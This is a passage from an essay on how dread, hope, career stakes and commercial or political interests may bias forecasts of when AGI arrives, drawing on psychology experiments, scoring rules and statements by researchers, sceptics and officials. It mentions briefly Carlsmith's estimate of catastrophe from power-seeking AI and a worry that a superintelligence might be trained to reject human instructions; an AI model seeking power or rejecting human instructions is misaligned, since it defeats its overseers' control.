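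A small first error does her almost no harm. If she lowers her belief from 50% to 49%, she avoids 0.01 units of distress and loses only 0.00025 through the error, a fortieth as much. Brunnermeier and Parker get the same result in their fuller model, so they expect people to be at least slightly optimistic about most things.

The distortion shrinks as the penalty for false beliefs rises. The table below also converts each belief into a median forecast, assuming that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year until it arrives. Without the distortion, the median would be 15 years.

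| Cost of acting on a false belief (k) | Chance of AGI within 15 years that she believes | Her median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 10% | 99 years |
| 2.5 | 30% | 29 years |
| 5 | 40% | 20 years |
| 10 | 45% | 17 years |
| 50 | 49% | 15 years |

Someone whose life would be the same whatever she believed about AGI has a low k. Bénabou and Tirole note that economists often say the same of voters, who lose little by being wrong because a single vote rarely changes an election. A safety researcher who chooses projects based on her forecast should have a higher k. But k only includes losses that she feels herself, and if she is wrong and the world is unprepared, nearly all of the harm falls on other people.

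Unlike the professor with an asymmetric loss, this researcher believes the late date she gives.

### Electric shocks and coloured dots

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, tested a model of the same form in experiments with 1,714 people. In the first experiment, 60 people in an Amsterdam laboratory watched striped patterns flash on a screen for 150 milliseconds and said whether the stripes tilted left or right. Before each flash, the experimenters told them which tilt would bring a one-in-three chance of an electric shock within the next eight seconds. Their answers had no effect on the shocks, and they could win money for accuracy, so they had good reason to report what they saw.

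In the experiment that used a shock, people judged the tilt of flashing stripes correctly 72.3% of the time when the safe tilt appeared and 68.6% of the time when the dangerous one did. Three online experiments replaced the shock with a loss of money. In these, the gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns was about 17 percentage points when people judged the same stripes, 4 when they combined eight patterns in a row, and 8 when they judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Across the four experiments, people were right 78.1% of the time about safe patterns and 69.8% about dangerous ones, a gap of 8.3 points.

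In two of the experiments, Engelmann and colleagues included rounds with nothing to lose. Accuracy in those rounds was lower than on safe patterns but higher than on dangerous ones. Anxious people therefore did better than usual when the comforting answer was true, which carelessness caused by fear would not explain.

The gap was smaller when the evidence was clearer. In the shock experiment it was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and 2 or 3 for the easier ones. Higher bonuses for accuracy had much less effect. In the first three experiments, people took longer and said they concentrated harder when the bonus was up to 200 times as large, but they deceived themselves just as much. The dot experiment gave them up to 40 seconds, long enough to count the dots. Among people who said they sometimes counted, a higher bonus reduced the gap. The few who always counted were right 88% of the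 time and had no statistically significant gap.

These results count against the formula above. Engelmann and colleagues' model had the bonus in the same place as k and predicted that a bigger bonus would directly reduce self-deception, but it didn't. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5, which is like raising D, made people more anxious but did not significantly increase the gap. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that people deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, so a larger reward helps only if better evidence is available and the reward persuades them to gather it.

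Forecasting AGI is more like judging the flashing stripes than counting the dots. A researcher can read for another month and still have nothing she can count to settle disagreements about things like how quickly AI will speed up its own development. If Engelmann and colleagues are right, the high stakes will not protect her from wishful thinking. But bigger losses did not produce more self-deception, so a researcher who expects human extinction may be no more biased than one who expects to lose her job.

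An effect of this size would not explain decades of delay. The 8.3-point gap is between a push away from the truth and a push towards it, so each push is about 4 points. Taking 4 points off a 50% chance of AGI within 15 years would move the median in the table from 15 years to about 17. This is a rough estimate, because the gap varied fourfold between experiments, and Engelmann and colleagues warn against using their numbers to predict what happens elsewhere. The participants also waited seconds rather than years, and they could do nothing to prevent the shock, whereas a safety researcher's job is to prevent the harm. Engelmann and colleagues say future experiments should examine both differences.

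Other laboratory evidence is mixed. Bénabou and Tirole cite an experiment in which people played farmers or bakers and forecast the price at which they would later trade. Each group's forecasts leaned towards the price that suited it. Engelmann and colleagues report that a later study found the opposite. They think earlier experiments often failed to find wishful thinking because those experiments offered people gains rather than threatening them with losses. To test this, they ran a fifth experiment that presented the same payments to some people as losses and to others as gains. Those facing losses leaned towards the comforting answer by about 14 points, while those hoping for gains leaned about 5 points the other way.

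### People who would rather not know

People can also protect a comforting belief by avoiding information. Huntington's disease is an incurable inherited brain disease, and a child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. An accurate and fairly cheap test exists, but many people at risk never take it. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011), in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing*, found that untested people were optimistic about their chances. They made decisions about children, savings and work as if they did not have the disease, while people who knew they had it behaved quite differently. According to a 2012 summary of the same title from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), untested people put their risk much lower than it really was.

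Oster and her co-authors show that Brunnermeier and Parker's model can account for this behaviour with reasonable parameter values. Engelmann and colleagues are more careful, because their study did not randomly assign people to want good news and so cannot show that a wish to avoid anxiety caused the optimism.

Bénabou and Tirole describe similar behaviour with money. Investors check their portfolios more often on days when the market is up. In a study by Wiswall and Zafar, students guessed the average earnings of graduates and then learned the true figure. Students who had guessed too low raised their forecasts of their own earnings by $347 for every $1,000 of error, while those who had guessed too high cut theirs by only $159.

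A forecaster could push her AI forecast later even if she reasons honestly from every result she reads. She might open every article about a model failing at a simple puzzle and skip the ones about a model doing a week of programming.

Bénabou and Tirole also explain why this sort of denial might spread through some groups and not others. If colleagues who ignore a danger make it worse, the danger becomes harder to think about, so more people ignore it, a pattern they call "Mutually Assured Delusion". Engineers at a company racing to build AGI may be in this position, because each colleague who carries on as usual makes an early arrival more frightening. Safety researchers may be in the opposite position, because someone whose colleagues are all working on the problem can admit that AGI is close without feeling that nobody will do anything about it. If so, dread should push forecasts later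 among AI researchers in general more than among safety researchers.

### What AI researchers have reported about themselves

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, told the *New Yorker* in 2015 that he did not expect human-level AI before 2070. He also expected governments to use it to terrorise people. When Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. Expecting human-level AI to arrive late must have made his decision to continue easier to live with, but there is no sign in the exchange that he chose the date for that reason.

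Hinton dreads what superintelligence might do, yet he moved his forecast for it earlier by decades. In May 2023 he left Google and told the *New York Times* that he had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer thought so. Soon afterwards he gave a range of 5 to 20 years, without much confidence. He said he had changed his mind because of what large language models could do, and because thousands of copies of a digital system can share what each one learns, which brains cannot. In a June 2025 podcast interview he said he had still not come to terms emotionally with what superintelligence might do to his children's future.

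Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, comes closer to admitting to motivated reasoning. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a blog post from August 2023, he wrote that it is painful for researchers to face the idea that they may have contributed to something very destructive, and that people naturally brush such ideas aside or take comfort in arguments against them. In a 2025 TED talk he said he should have seen the danger much earlier. He had thought human-level AI was decades or more away, but in 2023 he began to give a range of 5 to 20 years.

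Bengio's account is the best first-person evidence that dread can push forecasts later, but guilt plays a larger part in it than fear. He found it hard to accept that his life's work might be harmful, which is closer to having a stake in a research programme than to dreading AGI. He was also explaining why he had ignored a risk, and his belief that AGI was far off was only one of the reasons it was easy to ignore. Most of his colleagues expected AGI at a similar date, so it is hard to tell whether he held that belief because it was comforting.

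Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5% in a 2021 report, and later raised it to more than 10%. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he wrote that he had accepted the arguments for this risk for years without feeling them, and that they began to feel real when he saw what the newest models could do. The essay argues that a reasonable person who can predict that a future model will make her more worried already has a reason to be more worried now.

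If a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that by 2030 she will put the risk at 20% or more, she should already put it at 10% or more, because her estimate cannot be below zero in the other half of cases. Similarly, if she expects the next impressive model to bring her median date forward, and nothing is likely to push it back as far, she should bring it forward now.

On Carlsmith's account, which doesn't depend on wishful thinking, abstract arguments may move people less than things they can see, whether the news is good or bad. When an impressive model comes out, someone who had found the arguments too abstract should change her forecast quickly, whereas someone protecting a comforting belief should look for reasons why the model is less impressive than it seems. Hinton's change of view in 2023 looks more like the first case.

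Another participant in the debate over AI risk, who had spent years researching cognitive biases, described a huge temptation to overrate arguments that AI will be safe, because then everyone could stop objecting and build it. A frightened researcher can reduce her distress by deciding that AGI will be harmless, even if she still expects it next year. This lowers D in the formula and leaves p unchanged. As the evidence for near dates gets stronger, denial may take this form more often, and a survey of timelines would not detect it.

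### How fear and hope could bring dates closer

Fear can also make people expect AGI sooner. *Consider chilling out in 2028* is a mid-2025 essay by a writer who joined the rationalist community, a movement that has worried about AI since the 2000s. The writer suspects that many people who talk about doom carry old distress they don't recognise, and express it as a conviction that the world is in danger. On this account, they intensify one another's horror when they meet, and AGI always seems close. When it doesn't arrive, they move the date and stay just as frightened. The writer compares this to a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever.

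The writer offers this only as a hypothesis and asks readers to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 feels basically like 2025. One reader replied that this would be a poor test, since most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period. A forecast can also move later without anxiety. If AGI has the same chance of arriving in each remaining year, as the table above assumes, a calm and honest forecaster whose median is 15 years away will still have a median 15 years away after three uneventful years, so her date will be three years later. The later date would be suspicious only if she had given AGI a high chance of arriving during those years and then barely changed her view of how fast it was approaching.

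Waiting can also be worse than the event. Engelmann and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people paid to shorten the wait for an electric shock. A researcher who feels this way about AGI might find a near date easier to bear than 30 years of waiting. Other people expect the worst so that it will hurt less if it happens, which psychologists call defensive pessimism. In Engelmann and colleagues' study, participants who reported more of this habit showed less wishful thinking, but the relationship was statistically significant only after the experimenters excluded people who had found the instructions difficult.

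Urgency can be useful too. Bénabou and Tirole point out that people sometimes deceive themselves to stay motivated. A student may persuade herself that the next exam is harder than the last so that she keeps studying. Similarly, a safety researcher who believes she has three years rather than thirty may work evenings and weekends and feel that her work matters more. The participant who felt tempted by arguments for safety also listed emotional reasons to believe in doom, including loyalty to the group and the wish to be proved right. All of these could make a near date attractive even to someone who dreads it.

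People who think AGI will cure diseases or end ageing may want to live to see it. In the formula, they have a negative D. With D = −1 and the other numbers as before, a person puts the chance of AGI within 15 years at 70%, with a median of about 9 years. But the experiment with gains and losses suggests that hope distorts beliefs less than fear does, so hope may shift forecasts less than the formula implies.

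### Testing these mechanisms on forecasters

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested whether the wish to live to see AGI affects forecasts. They compared 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive with each forecaster's life expectancy. If people placed AGI just within their own lifetimes, older forecasters would give nearer dates and the predictions would cluster shortly before the forecasters' expected deaths. Armstrong and Sotala found no such cluster. Their sample came mostly from people who had chosen to make public predictions, so it is weak evidence of what everyone else believed.

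Nobody seems to have published an equally direct test of dread. If dread pushes forecasts later, then among people who have seen the same evidence, those who expect AGI to be more dangerous should give later dates. In Field's survey, safety researchers were less likely than academics to think AGI was distant, but this doesn't settle the question, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to become safety researchers. Even if safety researchers give the earliest dates in the field, those dates could still be later than the ones they would give if they were not afraid.

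An experiment modeled on the one about the traffic accident could avoid this problem. Half the forecasters would read a vivid description of AGI going badly, and the other half an equally vivid description of it going well. All of them would then read the same recent results on AI progress and give their forecasts. If the first group gave later dates, dread would be pushing forecasts later. If it gave earlier dates, anxiety would be fixing the group's attention on near dates, as the essay on 2028 suggests. The experiment would measure only the effect of a passing mood, and years of worry might have a different effect.

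If the wish for more research time pushes forecasts later, then among people equally worried about unsafe AGI, those who think the safety problem will take longer to solve should give later dates. Surveys could check this by asking respondents how many years of safety research they think are necessary and when they expect AGI. A correlation would still be ambiguous, because someone who thinks intelligence is hard to understand may sincerely expect both building AGI and making it safe to take a long time.

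The effect of a stake in a research programme is easier to isolate, since researchers sometimes change programmes for reasons unrelated to timelines, such as a laboratory closing or a grant running out. If a theorist who has to take a job testing current models gives earlier dates within a year, while her former colleagues do not, her old stake was probably affecting her forecast. Her new job would also show her more of what current models can do, so the comparison should also include people who saw the same models without changing jobs. A stake could also make forecasts earlier. Someone who has built a career on safety measures for the next few models has a reason to hope that AGI doesn't take 40 years, because the measures would be obsolete by then.

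## Sceptics, companies and officials with a stake in distant dates

Some people earn part of their living by doubting AI in public. They sell books and newsletters to readers who think the technology is overrated, and may lose those readers if they say AGI is close. Companies, investors and government officials can also benefit more from a distant date than a near one. But several of the best-known sceptics have hardly forecast AGI at all, because their arguments are about other questions.

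### Oversold, overvalued or far away

People often conflate three claims: that companies oversell their current AI products, that investors pay too much for AI firms, and that AGI is a long way off. Any of these can be true without the others. A chatbot that gives bad legal advice today may give good advice in three years. Investors lost fortunes in the dot-com crash of 2000, but internet use kept growing. Someone who expects AGI in 2060 might still think AI shares are underpriced if she expects today's tools to sell well.

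Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter and hosts a podcast about the technology industry, mainly attacks the finances of AI firms. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, considered Zitron the strongest critic of AI and wanted the two men to debate. Alexander answered that the finances matter a lot to investors but probably don't change much about the technology. If funding for AI ended tomorrow, he guessed, Google would hire its rivals' researchers, buy their data centres cheaply and continue a little more slowly, which might delay progress by a year or two. If every American company gave up, he thought China would reach the same point two or three years later.

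Another reader objected that a crash would also stop investment in the factories that make the chips. Suppose AI companies own one unit of computing power and AGI needs 16. They would get there in four years if their computing power doubled every year, but in 15 if a crash left them buying one unit a year. Better software would shorten both waits, but if AGI needs far more hardware than exists, a sceptic who is right about the finances could still be right about the date.

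Zitron sometimes makes claims about the technology itself. A reader quoted him as writing that large language models "are not going to magically sprout new capabilities". The reader replied that the models had already gone from predicting the next word to playing chess and writing code.

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, argue in their book *The AI Con* (2025) that "artificial intelligence" is largely a marketing label for various kinds of automation. They think promises of utopia and warnings of extinction both feed the hype. They reject the question of when AGI will arrive, so it is inaccurate to count them among forecasters with distant dates.

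Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) bases this forecast on how slowly organisations adopt new tools. They also deny that reaching AGI would have sudden effects. Someone could therefore accept their argument and still believe that a laboratory will have AGI by 2030.

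Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, comes closest to making the third claim. In January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions, which he has reviewed every New Year since. He did not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. This forecast is about robots, so a system that did all of a lawyer's work on a screen would not refute it.

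Yann LeCun thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence by themselves, partly because they learn from text rather than from the physical world. He objects to the method, and he has not always given a late date. In October 2024 he wrote that human-level AI would take several years if not a decade, and that this was consistent with the "several thousand days" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned for superintelligence.

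### Gary Marcus's dates

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, is probably the sceptic journalists quote most. His main claim is also about method. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*, an on-stage interview at a 2026 software conference, he argued that pure language models will not become AGI unless developers combine them with symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit rules and symbols. A year earlier, he told Hoffmann in *Not on the Best Path* that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns".

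After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus wrote in the *New York Times* that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote, under a headline about the "fever dream" of imminent superintelligence finally breaking. He gave no date in the article, but when he clarified his position, he put AGI roughly 8 to 15 years away, between 2033 and 2040. That whole range is earlier than 2050, the median date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts, though the definitions differ. Someone who read only the article would probably have guessed that he expected AGI much later than he did.

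Newspapers usually write their own headlines, so Marcus may not have chosen this one. An editor has good commercial reasons to prefer a headline about a fever dream breaking to "prominent sceptic expects AGI in the 2030s". The public can therefore come away expecting AGI later than anyone involved does, even if the sceptic states his forecast honestly.

In October 2025 Marcus wrote that "anyone expecting the current paradigm to be close to AGI is delusional". This was a strong claim, but only about the current paradigm. Eleven months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which did very well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles that a system has to explore before it can solve them. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said Astra appeared to be "a genuine advance". He also found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because Astra seemed to build symbolic models of the puzzles as it worked.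 He still denied that its scores proved AGI, and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

At the end of 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten tasks that AI might master. On the day of Astra's release, he believed no system had managed any of them. Three days later, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he thought Astra might manage one or two.

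### How a living can depend on doubt

Suppose a writer has 2,000 subscribers who each pay $100 a year because she is good at explaining why AI disappoints. She then concludes that AGI will probably arrive within five years. If she says so and 40% of her subscribers cancel, she loses $80,000 a year, starting almost at once. If she keeps quiet, any embarrassment may not come for five years.

If a sceptic's readers share her posts about AI's failures and ignore the ones about its successes, she will spend her time looking for failures, and after a few years she may sincerely expect AGI to come late.

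Little is publicly known about real sceptics' income. A profile on the website YesPress says Marcus has written six books and has more than 103,000 newsletter subscribers, but it doesn't say how many of them pay. He also writes regularly for the magazine Fortune, including a 2026 article called "9 reasons AI isn't going to take your job (yet)". One reader on Alexander's blog alleged that Zitron now charges for a large share of his posts, especially the most divisive ones, but gave no figures. Even with figures, a paywall would show only that Zitron, like most columnists, gets paid for his opinions.

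A sceptic can also have a stake in having been right first. In 2019 Marcus posted a remark by Yoshua Bengio about the need to extend deep learning, and noted that he had been saying much the same since 2012. Other researchers objected that he was claiming credit for views the field already held. A sceptic with this stake wants events to confirm his diagnosis, which need not involve a late date. Marcus, for example, could welcome Astra, a striking advance, as a victory for symbolic AI. He had already called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the biggest advance since the language model, and he counts it as another product that uses symbolic methods.

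In the 2019 dispute over *The AI Timelines Scam*, Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher and friend of Gary Marcus, said that Marcus, for all his criticism of enthusiasm about deep learning, was himself "partial to speaking rosily of nearish-term AGI". Lipton considered himself much more sceptical. In the same year Marcus and Rodney Brooks helped found a robotics company, Robust.AI, and founders of such a company need investors to believe in rapid progress by some method.

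Yann LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds AI that learns how the world works instead of predicting text. He now has a financial reason to call language models a dead end, but also one to say that his own approach will produce advanced AI fairly soon. A commercial rival of the leading method would tend to forecast a later date for other people's systems than for his own.

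### Sceptics who changed their minds

Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, had argued for decades that machines were very far from human thought. In a 2023 interview he said that recent systems had overturned his beliefs and that he now feared AI might soon leave humanity behind. He described this as traumatic. His reversal is some evidence that changing position is not ruinous for a sceptic. But he had less to lose than sceptics whose paying audiences expect them to debunk each new model, because his standing rested on older books about minds in general.

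Geoffrey Hinton brought his forecast forward by decades in 2023. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he was warning by November 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" left to act, and a senator was citing him in support of regulation. His reversal probably increased his public influence, since a warning is more newsworthy from someone who used to be calm. But he had built his reputation on making neural networks work, so their success confirmed his life's work even though it frightened him. A writer known for explaining why neural networks fail would have more to lose from a similar reversal.

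People who change their position quietly are harder to find. The participant in the 2019 dispute who later admitted to having been too pessimistic had also defended some public figures as saying only true things, but came to think they no longer did and blamed polarisation. This is one person's impression, but it fits a pattern in which an audience's views harden and the writer's views follow.

### Always saying "not this year"

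Sceptics can benefit from caution even without subscribers. In his essay *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), Alexander imagines several experts who follow a simple rule instead of doing their jobs. A security guard assumes every noise is the wind, and a futurist denies that any invention will matter. Alexander says you could replace either of them with a rock that has the rule carved on it. In another example, the queen of a volcanic island punishes advisers who raise false alarms and promotes those who always say that the volcano is quiet. After 500 years only the second kind are left, and the volcano kills everyone.

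Suppose AGI has a 5% chance of arriving in any given year until it does. A forecaster who says "not this year" every year will be right 95% of the time without learning anything about AI. The usual improvement on counting correct forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. The table compares someone who always says 0% with a perfect forecaster who always says 5%.

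| | Always says 0% | Says 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a year without AGI | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Score in the year AGI arrives | 1 | 0.9025 |
| Expected score each year | 0.05 | 0.0475 |

The perfect forecaster's expected score is better by only 0.0025, which is far too small a gap for anyone to notice from reputation. She also has the worse record in every year until AGI arrives. If the chance of AGI is 5% each year, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without it, leaving the person who always says no with a perfect score. Her advantage in the year AGI arrives makes up for 39 years without it. If AGI takes longer than that, the person who always says no will still have the better total when it arrives.

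Zvi objects in *Rock is Strong* that scoring would catch a futurist who gives every big change a tiny probability, because he will lose badly when the first one happens. For a single event, this is especially true of the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability he gave to what happened. If he says 0.1% each year, the year AGI arrives cancels the lead he built over about 77 quiet years against a rival who says 5%. If he says 0%, the penalty is infinite. But whichever scoring rule is used, he stays ahead until AGI arrives, and by then few people will be checking old forecasts.

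Zvi's better point is that the futurist has to answer many questions, and some unlikely things happen. Countries do become dictatorships, and cryptocurrency did become a big business. Over enough independent questions, a forecaster who correctly gives each event a 5% chance will reliably beat one who always says no. Under the Brier score, it takes about 300 questions for her expected lead to reach twice its standard deviation. Asking a sceptic for many smaller predictions, such as which tests AI will pass by when, would therefore help show whether the sceptic is doing more than repeating a rule. Brooks's yearly reviews and Marcus's ten tasks both help with this.

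Alexander suggests that experts drift towards the rule partly because it is safer to be wrong when others are wrong too, a pressure that academics also face. He also warns that the rule creates false confidence. If you think there is a 95% chance that AGI won't arrive this year, and five experts agree that it won't, you may feel nearly certain. But if all five were using the same rule as you, you have learned nothing and should stay at 95%.

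Zvi puts more of the blame on the queen, who asked for warnings and rewarded reassurance. He says she should have kept track of how often to expect an alarm and become suspicious after too many years without one. He also defends another of Alexander's characters, a weatherman who never predicts hurricanes. If the other forecasters' warnings are barely better than guesses, and each warning keeps the ships in port, the town may do better to ignore them. He makes an exception for dangers that could kill everyone, and names AGI as one. Alexander's readers also brought up the harm done by false alarms. One pointed out on Astral Codex Ten that evacuating a nursing home will almost certainly kill some residents who would have lived if they had stayed.

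"Not this year" is also a much weaker claim than it sounds. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the median arrival date is 13 or 14 years away. A columnist with that forecast could truthfully write every January that AGI will not arrive by December, and leave readers thinking it is generations away.

### Firms that dislike rules and investors who expect a crash

A company that wants to avoid regulation can benefit from distant forecasts because a minister who expects AGI in 2060 can leave the rules to a successor. The company might therefore fund sceptical experts or repeat existing late forecasts, much as tobacco firms funded and publicised doubts that smoking causes cancer.

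But a late date conflicts with what AI companies tell their customers and shareholders. They would do better to persuade people that AI will soon be enormously useful and will never be dangerous. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, appears comfortable with the first claim, and he doesn't seem to need a distant date to argue against rules. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at Astra's launch he said people would probably look back on "about this time", and perhaps on this model, as when AGI was created. A year earlier he had been one of the main donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI and began with more than $100 million.

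Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, declared after Astra's release that AGI had arrived. Nvidia would benefit from fewer controls on where it may sell chips, and a distant date for AGI might help it get them. But it also benefits from selling chips, and announcing that they produced AGI serves that interest better. Perhaps the announcement even helps with the controls, since people may worry less about what comes next if AGI is already here and nothing terrible has happened.

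Investors who bet against AI shares have a clearer reason to spread doubt, because they make money when other investors become less hopeful and the price falls. In late 2025 the fund manager Michael Burry disclosed options that would pay off if Nvidia and the software company Palantir fell. The options covered shares worth about $1.1 billion, though they cost him far less. Soon afterwards he started a paid newsletter. However, his best-known criticism was that technology companies exaggerate their profits by assuming that their chips will stay useful for too long. This accounting claim is compatible with AGI arriving next year, since rapid improvement in chips would both worsen the accounting problem and speed up AI progress.

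Investors of this kind also care about the next few months or years, so whether AGI arrives in 2035 or 2040 makes little difference to them. Their influence on forecasts is probably indirect. Journalists hear that AI is a bubble, and some conclude that the technology is also a fad.

### Officials in the Trump administration

In August 2025 two White House advisers publicly dismissed forecasts of rapid AI progress. One was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. Two days after GPT-5 was released, he wrote that "The Doomer narratives were wrong", in a post reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He argued that the "doomers" had expected one leading model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but the top models had similar scores and the companies kept overtaking one another. He called job-loss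 predictions "as overhyped as AGI itself", but added that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

Sacks' evidence was more about how AGI might arrive than when. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) gives his main conclusion as being that one company's model is unlikely to dominate the rest. Five companies that keep overtaking one another could still all reach AGI in the same year. Events in 2025 also could not test the prediction that AI would pull ahead by improving itself, because that would begin only once AI did most of the research.

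Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, cited GPT-5 when he wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Critics pointed out that almost nobody's median forecast for AGI had been 2025. They also noted that OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to a stronger model a few months later, or to a weaker one a few months earlier.

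A disappointing release is weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Suppose an official gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within three years. She thinks a release as disappointing as GPT-5 had a 50% chance if AGI is that close and an 80% chance if it isn't. After the release, she should lower her 20% to about 14%. To rule out AGI within three years, she would have to believe that such a release was almost impossible with AGI that close.

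Sacks and Krishnan both had reasons to prefer a later date. They had helped write policies that loosened regulation and encouraged companies to build data centres, and those policies would look reckless if AGI were about to arrive. The Straits Times' *Trump AI policy adviser Krishnan is giving up White House role* reports that Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. But technology investors also profit from excitement about technology. Sacks's post described strong progress with no single winner and no catastrophe, which is close to the best outcome for someone with many technology investments.

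Since then Sacks has opposed federal oversight while taking the technology more seriously. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026 he warned that pessimism could cost America the AI race. He left his post as czar that spring but remained influential. Trump's advisers had prepared an executive order on testing new models. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Top Trump artificial intelligence adviser to leave the White House*, Sacks persuaded Trump to delay signing it because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory. The final order gave the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, down from 90 in an earlier version. The newspaper noted that advisers outside government face different rules on conflicts of interest than officials do.

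In August 2026 David Sacks called a proposal for federal testing a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. In September Sacks told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that companies could manage the risks. He didn't argue that advanced AI was far off.

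By November David Sacks was treating superintelligence as a premise in his arguments. He predicted that Democrats, who had just won Congress, would build a censorship system far more powerful than any before it, "because we're talking about superintelligence here" (Freedom Bunker, *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026). In remarks that circulated in early December, he said his biggest worry was that a company would train a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions (Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

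Sacks's statements are poor evidence that his interests pushed a forecast later, because none of them gives a date for AGI. They are better evidence that his policy stayed the same while his description of the technology changed. He may treat superintelligence as hype when it would justify regulating companies and as real when it would justify fearing the government or a company he dislikes, or he may have changed his mind, since AI had improved a great deal in those 15 months. He had also said in May 2025 that losing control of a superintelligence was a legitimate worry, though one that people were exaggerating.

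In May 2026, Krishnan was part of the team that got Google, Microsoft and xAI to show the government their models before release. Someone who thought advanced AI was a distraction might not have sought this agreement, but it was also about cyberattacks, which existing models could already help with. Krishnan left the White House at the end of June and became an outside adviser, saying he would work on "some of the large challenges facing America on AI".

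### What sceptics say in reply

Sceptics can answer that optimists have far more money at stake. A newsletter earns a tiny fraction of what AI companies stand to gain if investors expect AGI soon. When Huang announced that AGI had arrived, he mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia systems and that another 400,000 Nvidia chips were coming into use. Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports that he gave no definition of AGI and that Marcus complained this muddied the debate. Marcus also noted that enthusiasts had been able to try Astra before its release and sceptics hadn't. That gives reviewers who want early access next time a reason to be enthusiastic.

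This argument applies well to the public debate as a whole, because money buys attention, but less well to a particular forecaster. Marcus and Zitron don't receive a share of Nvidia's revenue, so the money that could sway them is what they might personally gain or lose, and a small audience can matter more to its author than a trillion-dollar market.

*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks made a similar counter-charge, blaming public hostility to AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" with $1 billion behind it. By September 2026 he had added that politicians had an incentive to amplify fear during an election season. Some did campaign on the issue, including Michigan's new senator, Abdul El-Sayed, who had called for a pause in frontier development. One participant in the 2019 dispute thought the essay's author could have written an equally convincing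 essay to prove a bias towards long timelines, or towards either political party.

Sceptics can also say that their arguments should be judged on the evidence, whoever pays them. This is clearly right for claims about products. Zitron argued that characters in AI-illustrated storybooks change from page to page because language models rely on probability. A reader on Alexander's blog answered that the system drew each page without seeing the others, so showing it the earlier pages could fix the problem. Anyone with an image generator can check who was right without considering anyone's income.

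Forecasts of AGI are harder to check. The reply therefore protects Brooks, who publishes dates, better than it protects a columnist who only hints that AGI is far away. Readers can't test a hint, and its author faces no consequences if AGI arrives in 2031.

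## How to tell pressure from honest judgement

A motive for giving a late date proves little by itself, since a forecaster who would benefit from saying 2060 may also have concluded from the evidence that 2060 is right. To show that pressure moved a forecast, an outsider needs evidence that would look different if the pressure had had no effect.

### Public statements and anonymous answers

If many professors publicly give later dates for advanced AI than they believe, to avoid disapproval, the dates in anonymous surveys should be earlier than those in books, articles and interviews.

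In 2015, *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, found that the median public statement gave an earlier date than the median survey answer, by less than a decade at a very rough estimate. This is the opposite of what we would expect if pressure made public forecasts later.

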